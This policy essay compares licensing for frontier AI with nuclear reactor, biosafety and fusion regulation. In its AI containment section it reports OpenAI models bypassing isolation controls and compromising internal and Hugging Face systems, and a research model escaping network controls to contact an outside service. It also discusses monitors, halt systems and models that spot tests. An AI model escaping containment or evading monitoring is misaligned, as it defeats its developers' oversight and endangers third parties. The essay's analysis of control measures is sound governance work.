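# Licensing regimes for facilities developing frontier AI

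## What is a license, and what could be licensed in AI development?

A licensing regime for frontier AI would make it illegal to develop or run the most capable general-purpose AI models without a government's permission. Governments already license nuclear reactors, laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, new medicines and banks, and most proposals for AI borrow from one of these. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024), a policy essay, traces support for the idea to a worry that some harms from advanced AI could be so severe that rules that apply only afterward would come too late.

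### Licenses and their alternatives

A license is official permission without which an activity is illegal. The regulator usually attaches conditions to it and can take it away. The legal scholars Eric Biber and J.B. Ruhl, whose work Jotwell reviews, define a permit as an agency's permission to do a particular thing that the law otherwise forbids. They arrange permits on a spectrum from general exemption to general prohibition, and a permit near the exemption end may impose almost no burden on its holder. Their Regulatory Review article, *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*, notes that American agencies issue millions of permits. The word "license" alone is therefore not enough to tell how demanding a regime is.

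Nuclear regulators use the word "license" more narrowly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls any written permission from a regulator an "authorization", and a license is normally the main authorization for a whole facility or activity. The licensee is whoever has overall responsibility for that facility or activity. A license may require the licensee to get further approval before particular steps. This creates a hold point, where work must stop until the regulator agrees to let it continue. An AI developer could similarly hold a general license and still need consent for each large training run.

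British rules on ionizing radiation use milder alternatives to a full license for lower-risk work. Employers notify the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, of low-risk work, apply to it for registration of medium-risk work, and need its consent for high-risk work, according to HSE's *Ionising radiation*. Consent corresponds to a full license. Very small amounts of radioactive material are exempt, and employers whose staff work in air with radon above a set level only have to notify (HSE, *What you need to do*). A dentist with an X-ray machine needs registration but not consent (HSE, *How to notify or apply*). The steps differ mainly in how much the regulator examines. HSE will ask existing registration holders about the extent and purpose of their work, while consent holders must supply a safety assessment (HSE, *Overview*).

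Certification after the fact comes later in the sequence. Someone examines finished work and attests that it meets a standard, as an electrician does after rewiring a house. A refusal can force repairs, but the work has already happened. (The IAEA also counts some certificates as authorizations, so the moment of the examination matters more than the name on the document.)

Liability takes effect last, after harm has occurred. No one needs permission beforehand, but whoever causes harm may have to pay for it in court. At a 2023 U.S. Senate hearing on AI (*Senate Hearing 118-037*), Senator Lindsey Graham gave the example of a ladder. If it fails, the buyer can sue the maker, although there are also standards for making ladders. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that licensing exists alongside liability and self-regulation in many industries, though sometimes with friction.

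Carpenter and Ezell also single out a stricter kind of licensing, which they call approval regulation, in which the regulator requires the firm to run tests and uses the results to decide whether it may proceed. A license that depends on a fee or a background check also restricts entry, but it doesn't depend on test results. Under approval regulation, the regulator probably sets a higher bar for launching a product than the firm would, so the firm tests more and follows the regulator's methods more closely. A firm with more products on the way has a further reason to keep the regulator's good opinion. Most of the cost comes from the experiments, and very little from the decision itself.

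### What a license can attach to

Legislators have to choose the thing that needs the license. There are five main options, and each has a rough counterpart in AI.

| The license attaches to | Everyday example | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| A site | The premises of a pub that sells alcohol | A data center |
| An activity | Fishing in a river | A training run |
| A product | A prescription medicine | A finished model |
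| A material | The explosives in a shop's stock of fireworks | Advanced chips, or a model's weights |
| A company | A bank | The developer |

One business can fall under several of these at once. A pharmacy needs approved premises, sells medicines that each have their own approval, and keeps its morphine under separate rules for controlled drugs. The table's right-hand column is less settled than it looks, because different companies may control the chips, the training run and the finished model.

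### How a company makes a frontier model

A developer first needs a data center full of specialized chips, which it may own or rent from a cloud company. Its staff also collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other data.

The next step is the training run. A new model is a network of artificial neurons whose connections have random strengths, and it can do nothing useful. During pre-training, the first and largest part of the run, software feeds the model billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the connection strengths, known as weights, whenever the model makes errors. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a very large file of numbers, and anyone who has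 the file and enough chips can run the model.

In post-training, developers refine the raw model by training it further on selected examples, rewarding good answers and penalizing bad ones. They typically alternate this training with tests until they are satisfied with the results. They then combine the model with other software, such as filters that block harmful requests or tools that let it browse the web and carry out long tasks.

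Deployment can be internal or external. In internal deployment, the company uses the model for its own work, before or without any public release. In external deployment, the company may keep the weights and let customers use the model over the internet, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Developers keep changing a model after release, often by training it further. Bengio and colleagues stress that these stages overlap and that different companies sometimes carry out different stages.

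### Where a license could apply

Smith divides AI development into three licensable stages (hardware, training and deployment), using Microsoft and OpenAI as an example. Microsoft, which supplied the hardware, would need a license for its high-performance data centers. OpenAI would apply for a development license to train a model in one of them, and a deployment license before offering it to customers. A government could instead issue a single license before development begins and require the developer to keep meeting its conditions, or require a license only for deployment and refuse it to models that a company had trained carelessly.

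Under nuclear law, a reactor's developer needs a permit to build it and a separate license to operate it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) draws on this precedent and considers three points at which AI developers could need permission: before training a model, before releasing its weights, and before giving customers access to it over the internet.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how such gates could develop from notification requirements. A company would first notify the government of a planned frontier training run. Later it would also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually it could need the regulator's approval before starting the run, as is already required for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Data centers would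 first report their size, and later submit usage reports and admit inspectors. Auditors could check these reports by sending cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the check doesn't reveal what the chip is computing. Finally, independent tests would inform the decision on whether the company may release the model.

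A license could even apply to the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would not carry out a very large training run without a cryptographic license from an authority. The license could expire after a set time, so the authority could revoke it by not renewing it.

Licensing a later stage of development gives the regulator more evidence but less control. Before training, a regulator can still stop the model from being built, but nobody yet knows what it will be able to do. Belfield notes that people often discover a model's abilities only after training, or even after deployment, which is why governments have used the amount of computation as a stand-in for ability. Before release, the regulator can look at test results, but by then the weights exist and a thief can copy them. Smith warns that a poorly secured data center could train a frontier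 model that a rival state promptly steals.

Internal deployment is the easiest stage to miss. In Smith's worked example, the last license covers use by customers, so a company could use a finished model for its own projects without that license. A product license would also have to specify how much change to a model requires a new application, because a developer can retrain a model soon after release, while a drug's molecule stays the same after approval.

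### Where is the facility?

A licensed nuclear facility has a clear physical location. The IAEA defines a "site area" as the area around an authorized facility where its management may directly start emergency measures, typically the land inside the security fence. The hazard, the people who control it and the means of shutting it down are all in one place, and one licensee has overall responsibility.

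Frontier AI development is not contained in a single site. A developer's researchers may sit in a San Francisco office and start a training run on rented chips two thousand miles away, in another company's building. Staff then copy the weights to other data centers, perhaps in several countries, to serve customers there.

A law could define "the facility" as the data center, the developer's office or wherever the model weights are held, but each definition would leave something out. A license for the data center would cover chips, power and physical security, but the owner may not know what a tenant is computing. A license for the office would cover the people who make the decisions, but very little of the hazard is there. The weights are the closest thing to a dangerous material, but they can be stored in many places at once, and after an open release anyone can hold a copy.

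Drug law suggests a way around the problem. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with a drug's sponsor, the firm that prepares and submits the application, and Carpenter and Ezell note that this need not be the firm that discovered the molecule. An AI law could likewise make the developer the licensee, wherever it works, and require as a condition of the license that it train only in approved data centers. This seems the most workable reading of "facility", and it fits the IAEA's usage, in which a license can cover an activity as well as a place. The regulator would, however, depend on the developer to disclose where it conducts its training runs and stores its weights.

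### The proposals of 2023

The idea of licensing AI reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when senators questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Senator Graham said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether AI tools should need a license too. Altman agreed. According to the U.S. Senate record, the first reform he listed was a federal body that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licenses. He also wanted audits by independent experts and specific tests before deployment, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.

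Altman intended his licensing scheme for later systems, on the way to artificial general intelligence, not for the models of 2023. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and AI critic, wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any product reached a hundred million people. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency, though she conceded that some tools might need a license.

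That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework for a law. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. Licensing requirements would include managing risks, testing models before deployment and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and injured people could still sue. The framework uses "register" and "license" almost interchangeably and does not specify when the body could refuse an applicant, although the power to refuse is the main difference between licensing and registration.

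The AGORA database of AI policy documents lists the framework as proposed but not enacted (*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023). MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* reports that the framework's sponsors have since introduced a bill that would require testing before deployment. Altman's position moved further, and by May 2025 he was asking senators for sensible regulation that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) called this testimony worlds away from his 2023 appearance.

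### What licensing takes for granted

Graham's comparison with a power plant raises the question of whether licensing, which governments developed for visible, well-understood hazards, can work for one that is hidden and changes fast. Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that drug approval relies on. The regulator can identify the product and the firm, knows most of what could go wrong, such as liver damage, and has statistics for measuring it. It also sees the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company does. Developing a drug in secret is hard, partly because insurers pay only for recognized treatments.

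Frontier AI meets few of these conditions comfortably. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that regulators can easily define the product or put probabilities on harms not yet observed. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testing before deployment has become less dependable and could miss dangerous abilities.

Belfield is more hopeful, arguing that frontier AI is physically conspicuous. Only five to ten companies matter, and many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three manufacturers, fewer than for any of the dual-use nuclear goods under international export controls. Belfield estimates that the data center for a frontier training run in 2030 could draw five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Belfield also notes that some developments would undermine the argument, such as more efficient algorithms and methods for spreading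 a training run over many sites. Even if a facility is easy to see, an inspector can count its chips and measure its electricity use without learning what the model inside can do.

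## How are dangerous research facilities licensed and contained?

Inspectors cannot see radiation or a virus, just as they cannot see the abilities of an AI model. Regulators of nuclear reactors and high-containment laboratories therefore focus on what separates the hazard from the public, such as walls, filters, valves, operating limits and trained staff. An operator must show that these safeguards work before it receives a license and throughout the license period.

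### Licensing a nuclear reactor

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors. Under the traditional process, a company needs a construction permit before it builds the parts of the plant that affect safety. To apply, it submits a preliminary safety analysis report, which describes the site, the design and the accidents the design must withstand. The NRC can grant the permit while parts of the design are unfinished, but the company then risks the agency rejecting those parts later.

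To run the reactor, the company needs an operating license, which requires a final safety analysis report covering a set of possible accidents one at a time. For example, the report estimates how hot the metal tubes around the fuel would get if the largest cooling pipe broke, before emergency water reached them. The NRC's long-standing limit is 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C), because hotter tubes react quickly with steam and turn brittle.

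The report is the American counterpart of a safety case. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) leaves more of the argument to the operator, who chooses the methods and must show that the risk is as low as is reasonably practicable. This approach works better than a fixed number for unfamiliar designs, but compliance is harder to check, and the regulator needs enough expertise to judge the operator's argument.

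An American operating license comes with technical specifications, which turn the safety analysis into rules for the control room. Most of them belong to one of these types:

- A safety limit is a value, such as a fuel temperature, beyond which a barrier may fail.
- A safety system setting lies some way below that limit, and the reactor shuts down automatically on reaching it.
- A limiting condition for operation lists the equipment that has to be working, and how long the reactor may run if some of it is not.
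- A surveillance requirement fixes how often staff must test the equipment.

An operator who exceeds a safety limit has to shut the reactor down and can't restart it without the NRC's permission.

Nuclear regulators set hold points at several stages. Under a newer type of license that covers construction and operation, the NRC and the company agree in advance on a list of inspections and tests, and the company may not load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant has passed every one. Unit 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia had 398 such items, and the NRC made its finding in August 2022. British operators also need ONR's consent to restart a reactor after each periodic maintenance shutdown, which takes place every 18 months to three years, depending on the type of reactor.

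An American reactor licensee may alter its plant or try a new experiment without new approval if the change doesn't affect the technical specifications and raises the risks in the safety analysis by no more than a minimal amount. It must record its reasoning, which inspectors can read later. A similar rule could help with AI models that developers keep retraining after approval, although the rule works for reactors because their safety analysis already covers the accidents that matter.

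The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally stationed at least two resident inspectors at each operating power plant. It can also order a plant to shut down immediately. In March 1987 it shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room, even though no equipment had failed.

A reactor's license stays in force after the reactor shuts down. The owner certifies that the reactor has permanently stopped operating and that its fuel has been removed, and then normally has up to 60 years to dismantle the plant and clean the site, using money it has set aside. If the land is to be released for unrestricted use, the NRC ends the license only when the remaining radioactivity would give a person there no more than 25 millirem a year, less than a tenth of the natural background. AI has no obvious counterpart to this stage, other than a duty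 to delete or lock away every copy of a retired model's weights.

### Research reactors

Research reactors are a closer match for an AI laboratory than power plants. About thirty operate under NRC licenses, mostly at universities, and they produce neutrons for experiments and training. Their heat output ranges from a few watts to 20 megawatts, compared with more than 3,000 megawatts for a large power reactor. Research reactors go through the same licensing stages as power reactors, but the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to impose only the minimum regulation that safety and security allow, so that research can be widespread and diverse. Inspectors visit every year or two instead of being stationed on site.

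Lighter rules can still keep a facility shut after an accident. In February 2021, operators at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in Maryland restarted their 20-megawatt reactor with one fuel element not properly latched in place. Latching relied on staff following a procedure and checking their own work. The element overheated and partly melted. Radiation monitors triggered an automatic shutdown that limited the damage, and no one received a dose above the legal limit. Because the fuel had exceeded a safety limit, the institute needed the NRC's permission to restart the reactor, which it received in March 2023.

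American reactor licensing is changing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal that would be perhaps the largest revision in a generation. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes a proposal that also covers oversight, under an executive order directing the agency to encourage new nuclear power. In October 2026 the NRC finalized a narrower rule that lets applicants draw on the Energy or War Department's earlier authorization of a demonstration reactor. Applicants must still meet the NRC's own requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). An AI regulator would need a similar rule, since developers will want to reuse one model's test results for its successor.

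### Licensing a biology laboratory

American laboratories sort their work into four biosafety levels, which come from a manual by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health.

| Level | Typical organisms | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strains that don't make healthy adults ill, such as harmless *E. coli* | Ordinary benches, hand-washing |
| 2 | Causes of moderate disease, such as *Salmonella* | Limited access, ventilated cabinets for work that creates splashes or aerosols |
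| 3 | Organisms that can kill when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inward, cabinets for all open work |
| 4 | Often fatal organisms with few or no treatments, such as Ebola virus | Air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets, double filtering of exhaust air, treatment of all waste |

The containment level depends on both the organism and the laboratory's assessment of what its staff plan to do with it. Growing a large volume or creating an aerosol can call for stricter precautions than running a routine diagnostic test on the same organism.

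The manual is only guidance, but it gains legal force through federal grant conditions and the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC runs with the Department of Agriculture. Congress first regulated shipments of dangerous pathogens in 1996, after a man obtained plague bacteria by mail order. It extended the rules to possession and use in 2002, after the anthrax letters.

The program covers several dozen pathogens and toxins, on a list that the two agencies review at least every two years. Anyone who wants to hold one has to register. Applicants list the organisms, rooms, investigators and planned work, and name a "responsible official" who answers for compliance. Registration lasts up to three years. Before getting access, each person must pass an FBI check, which rules out people with serious criminal convictions, among others. Inspectors visit before the agencies grant or renew a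 registration, and can come unannounced in between. Even a registered facility needs separate approval before some experiments, such as giving a listed organism resistance to a drug that doctors use against it.

For the most dangerous group on the list, known as Tier 1, the rules add continuing checks on staff and at least three successive security barriers. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or the barriers must be strong enough to delay an intruder until they do. Judging barriers by whether they hold until responders arrive is a useful standard for AI as well.

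The agencies can suspend work at once. In July 2019 the CDC halted research on listed agents at the U.S. Army's main biodefense institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Flooding the year before had damaged the steam plant that sterilized the institute's wastewater. The chemical system that replaced it leaked, and staff did not consistently follow the new procedures it required. The institute regained permission for some of its work that November.

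A list has gaps, however. The tuberculosis bacterium can kill and spreads through the air, but it isn't a select agent, and a private American laboratory that takes no federal money can work on it without a federal biosafety license. Regulators have partly addressed this by listing some pathogens according to how scientists make them. Since 2021 the list has included laboratory-made hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19, but not the ordinary COVID-19 virus.

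Britain relies less on a single list than the United States does. Employers must notify HSE before they first use pathogens in the higher hazard groups. Work on genetically modified organisms is divided into four classes by risk. Work in the two highest classes needs consent before it begins, as does high-risk radiation work. Laboratories need licenses for certain animal pathogens. A separate antiterrorism law covers security and lets the government bar individuals from access to listed pathogens. The British system is more complete than the American one but harder to follow, with several laws applying to the same stored samples.

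In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped to farms near Pirbright, in southern England, most likely through old and damaged drains that carried waste from a vaccine company and a government-funded institute on the same site. The two had disagreed over who should pay for repairs. The agriculture ministry licensed the site and was also an important customer of the institute, and an official review recommended moving regulation to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Companies that train AI models in rented data centers also share infrastructure, so a license should state who is responsible for each barrier.

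### Why engineers trust some barriers more than others

A typical power reactor has three main barriers to keep radioactive material from escaping. Sealed metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel and its pipes hold the tubes and the cooling water, and a thick concrete building surrounds them. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, about half of the core melted, but the building kept in nearly all of the radioactivity.

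Operators test each barrier differently. They check the cooling water for radioactive iodine, which is a sign of a leaking fuel tube. They leave pieces of the vessel's steel inside the reactor, then take them out years later and break them to measure how brittle the vessel has become. They pump air into the building to the pressure of a serious accident and measure how much escapes. The limit is often around 0.1% of the air per day. They repeat this test about every 10 to 15 years and test the hatches and valves more often.

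Biology laboratories test their barriers in a similar way. Technicians release an oil mist on one side of an exhaust filter and scan the other side for droplets. They use smoke to check that air flows inward, and cut the power to check that the airflow doesn't reverse. To test an autoclave, which sterilizes waste with steam, they run it with a vial of very heat-resistant spores inside and see whether any grow afterward.

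Several barriers are better than one mainly if they fail independently. Suppose that each of three barriers fails once in a hundred emergencies. If the failures have nothing to do with one another, all three fail together with a probability of

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Now suppose that a single event, such as a flood, can disable all three and happens in one emergency in a thousand. The combined risk is then slightly more than one in a thousand, about a thousand times worse, and improving any single barrier hardly changes it. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami flooded the backup generators and electrical panels that several reactors relied on, and cooling systems that had seemed separate stopped working together.

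Engineers also prefer passive barriers, which work without power, moving parts or a decision. The IAEA ranks safety features by how passive they are, with a solid wall at the top because nothing has to happen for it to work. Systems that need a signal to start but then work by themselves rank lower. For example, some control rods hang from electromagnets and fall into the reactor when the current stops. Some research reactors have fuel that weakens the nuclear reaction within thousandths of a second as it heats up, without any instruments.

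Procedures are less reliable because people get tired, take shortcuts and leave for other jobs. Tests of procedures are also weaker evidence of later performance. A filter that passes today will very probably work tonight, but watching staff follow a procedure mostly shows how they behave when watched.

### What the equivalent would be in an AI laboratory

An AI laboratory has to prevent outsiders and employees from stealing model weights. It also has to prevent a model running on its computers from gaining access to systems that its developers meant to keep off limits. Ordinary security measures address theft. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, set out five security levels for model weights, ranked by the attackers each should stop, from amateurs to the most capable states. They resemble biosafety levels, but are based on the attacker rather than the organism being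 handled.

Because the file of weights is so large, a company can also protect it with a nearly passive barrier, a limit on how fast data can leave the building. This makes theft slow enough to notice. A one-terabyte file, for instance, takes more than eleven days to pass through a connection that carries one megabyte per second. Anthropic, another leading AI developer, announced such limits in May 2025. As with the three barriers around Tier 1 pathogens, the limit only has to delay the thief for longer than the company takes to respond.

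Containing a running model is harder because it needs computers to run and developers often want it to use tools. The simplest measure is to train it without live internet access. Physically disconnecting the computers from the network creates a barrier that needs almost no active operation, but companies mostly rely on software settings, which can contain mistakes.

OpenAI has published the fullest recent account of such measures. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation with reduced safeguards, its models bypassed the controls isolating them. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and that nobody had told them to target, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In August the company disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training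 that rewards good results, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had also put its largest planned run on hold, and described new isolation and monitoring. The monitoring alone uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

On November 18 OpenAI followed with *Managing frontier AI risk* (summarized in Japanese in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). The document divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't think it can yet trust a model's good behavior to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, behind three nested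 boundaries: a sandbox that limits what the model may touch, a virtual machine that separates the work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary around the whole cluster. The company continually tests this containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

Internal deployment removes much of this containment. Employees use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. Before deploying a model internally, the company tests whether it tends to get around safety restrictions. Some of these tests replay records of earlier coding work. After deployment, the company monitors all of the model's output, especially for attempts to send confidential data outside. Biology has no real counterpart to this stage, because researchers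 don't take pathogens out of the containment laboratory for use in everyday work.

This suggests that a license should treat internal deployment as a separate hold point. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its safety policy of April 2025, already goes partway by requiring safeguards during development for models in its highest risk category, whether or not the company plans to release them. A regulator could also limit which systems a model may access before review, and expand the list as evidence accumulates.

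### The September pause and the 35-second halt

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the network controls and contacted an outside service. (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story, gives September 2, probably in error.) According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

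The company stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools until October 1, while it investigated and added blocks in two independent layers. TechSpot reports that the company would abandon training of the model involved and start a new run.

OpenAI said in August that, for the most serious alerts, staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If that rule applied to this incident, only a month later, the response took about five times as long as it should have. By the standard of the Tier 1 laboratories, containment had already failed and the response was slow.

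To halt research jobs faster, OpenAI uses a central system that connects all the jobs in which its models produce output. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a model's output ends no more than 35 seconds after a decision to stop the job. The halt works at the level of the shared computing service, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. 日本時事新聞 attributes the delay to the time the system takes to recheck stored permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. Model output also stops if the Control Room itself breaks down, which is probably the best feature of the design. Control rods held by electromagnets work on the same principle.

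However, the 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop the model. In September the alert and its acknowledgment took up to 18 minutes, so even a perfect halt would have left the model active for most of that time. A licensing authority should therefore ask for the whole interval, from the first forbidden action to the last output, and measure it in unannounced drills. Reactor operators similarly time how long the control rods take to fall.

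Halting an AI model has one advantage over shutting down a reactor. A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, initially at about 6% or 7% of full power, and needs cooling for a long time afterward. A model does nothing without computing power, provided no copy is running elsewhere.

OpenAI itself decided to stop and to resume. Under the process OpenAI set out in 2025, its Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, its leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee provides oversight. The Maryland research reactor waited two years for another body's permission to restart, while OpenAI resumed on its own judgment after eleven days. The two repairs are too different for this comparison to show much by itself, but a company that loses money every day has an obvious reason to find its own evidence sufficient. KSL reported that, three weeks after the restart, the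 outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

OpenAI accepts that the evidence should become more formal. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings behavior that nobody has studied yet.

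### Where the comparison breaks

The table sets the three kinds of facility side by side, with OpenAI's measures as the example for AI.

| | Reactor | High-containment biology laboratory | AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Radioactive material in the fuel | Live pathogens and toxins | A model that acts on computer systems, and weights that a thief can copy |
| Barrier | Fuel tubes, steel vessel, concrete building | Cabinets or suits, inward airflow, filters, waste treatment | Sandbox, virtual machine, network boundary, controls on access to weights |
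| Test of the barrier | Water samples, steel samples, air-pressure tests | Oil mist, smoke, power cuts, heat-resistant spores | Simulated attacks by the company's own models, reviews by outside evaluators |
| Who may order a stop | The operator or the NRC; automatic systems also act | The laboratory, the CDC or the Department of Agriculture | OpenAI's staff and leadership; automatic systems also act |

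A reactor license can limit how much fuel the site holds and how much power it produces, which caps the amount of radioactive material an accident could release. Smaller amounts justify lighter rules, which is part of the case for regulating fusion machines less strictly. AI models have no comparable quantity to limit, because a model's file size stays the same when further training makes it more dangerous, and a second copy costs almost nothing.

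In biology, the select agent rules exempt small amounts of some toxins. They set no minimum for live organisms, because a few cells can grow into billions, so they regulate by the kind of organism and the planned work. AI regulators can borrow this approach only if they can identify which kinds of model are dangerous. For pathogens, that knowledge came from decades of observing disease.

The other, more serious difference is that a capable model can try many routes through a barrier and learn from its failures. Pathogens evolve, but neither they nor steam can deliberately search a building for weaknesses. A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. The air-pressure test of a reactor building gives roughly the same result whoever carries it out, but a failed simulated attack shows only that one attacker found no way through in the time available. That result becomes less useful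 as soon as a stronger model arrives.

Adaptation also makes it less reasonable to treat the barriers as independent. The earlier calculation treated the three failures as chance events, but a model that gets through one software boundary may be able to use the same skill on the next. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defense against other models. If a model shares training data or methods with the model guarding it, the two may share blind spots, which would give the barriers a common cause of failure.

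Containment can still be useful, but it should rely on barriers that a model can't talk its way past, such as missing cables and slow connections, and on a halt that takes effect whenever the control system fails. A license for an AI laboratory should also expire sooner than one for a reactor, perhaps with each new model, because the evidence supporting it goes out of date much faster.

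## How is fusion research licensed, and why more lightly than fission?

Fusion companies plan to build power plants that emit radiation and use radioactive fuel, yet in the United States and Britain they won't need a reactor license. Both countries chose lighter regulation before any company had a working plant. A government that licensed AI development would also have to choose a legal category for facilities that are still changing.

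### The hazard

A fission reactor splits heavy atoms such as uranium. Each split releases neutrons that can split more atoms, so the reaction sustains itself and operators must control it. Fusion joins light atoms, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. They fuse only in a plasma, an electrically charged gas, that is hotter than the center of the sun. Magnets or lasers must confine the plasma. If the confinement fails, the plasma cools and the reaction stops by itself.

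The main danger is therefore the radioactive material on the site. Tritium loses half its radioactivity in about 12 years. Its radiation is too weak to get through skin, but people can breathe tritium in or drink it in water, and it seeps through hot metal. Neutrons from the reaction also make the surrounding structure radioactive, and this material builds up over the years. The plasma wears away the chamber wall and produces radioactive dust, which can escape from a damaged building much more easily than solid steel. The NRC describes these hazards in a proposed rule, *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), and expects the heat left in the structure after shutdown to be too low to require the emergency cooling systems that fission reactors need.

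The hazard varies a lot between fusion designs. Two deuterium atoms produce tritium about half the time they fuse. Fusing hydrogen with boron would produce far fewer neutrons, but it needs much higher temperatures. One set of detailed rules could therefore easily be too strict for some machines and too weak for others.

### The choice before the Commission

In 2009 the five-member Commission that heads the NRC declared that it had authority over commercial fusion, but told its staff to wait until commercial use was more predictable. A law of 2019 then required the NRC to write rules for advanced reactors, including fusion, by the end of 2027. In January 2023 the staff offered the Commission three options:

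- Treat fusion machines as "utilization facilities", the legal category for reactors. The staff would write new rules for fusion within that category, and NRC slides note that state regulators would have no role.
- License the radioactive material that the machines use and produce, known in law as "byproduct material". The same rules already cover equipment ranging from portable gauges to large industrial irradiators.
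- Start with byproduct material rules and later write criteria for moving more hazardous machines into the reactor category. The staff called this the hybrid approach.

The staff recommended the hybrid. In NRC's *Response to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2022), they had suggested that the criteria could depend on how much tritium a site held and how radioactive its structure became. So the hybrid would probably have led to a fixed threshold.

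On April 13, 2023, the Commission chose the byproduct material option instead. All five commissioners voted for it, according to *NRC Commissioners vote on regulatory framework for fusion*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Chair Christopher Hanson thought the option could be scaled to a range of hazards and would be ready before companies applied. Commissioner Annie Caputo thought it suited the low risk of the proposed machines. Commissioner David Wright argued that reactor requirements would reduce the risk too little to justify the burden.

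Bradley Crowell objected to the hybrid in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-23-0001*, arguing that writing decision criteria into a rule would create uncertainty that could hold back development. Until the NRC wrote the threshold, developers could not have known whether a state or the NRC would license their larger machines, though a published threshold would normally make this clear.

### An escalation rule without a number

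The Commission left room for stricter treatment later. Under Clark's *Staff Requirements* (2023), the memo recording the decision, the staff should notify the Commission and recommend action if they determine, after consulting the states, that an anticipated design "presents hazards sufficiently beyond those of near-term fusion technologies".

The memo does not define "sufficiently beyond" by a dose, quantity of tritium or power level. It sets no deadline, and the Commission does not have to accept the staff's recommendation. The memo's best feature is the word "anticipated", which lets the staff raise the matter while a machine is still being designed.

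Wright had proposed a sharper test. *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-23-0001* lists six characteristics that justify the lighter rules:

1. The machine contains no fissionable material, so a chain reaction is impossible.
2. In an accident, the fusion reaction stops without anyone intervening.
3. The structure needs no active cooling after shutdown to keep radioactive material inside.
4. A credible accident, including sabotage, would give a person offsite a dose of less than 1 rem, or about three years of natural background radiation.
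5. Fusion cannot continue without working equipment, such as magnets and fuel injectors.
6. The machine poses no significant risk of producing material for nuclear weapons.

Under Wright's version, the staff would return to the Commission if they identified future designs that lacked these characteristics. Only one characteristic includes a number, but an outsider could check a design against all of them. The NRC's 2026 proposal describes near-term machines by five similar characteristics, leaving out the one about weapons. These five appear in the explanation accompanying the rule, not in the regulation itself, so a machine that lacked one would not automatically move to another category.

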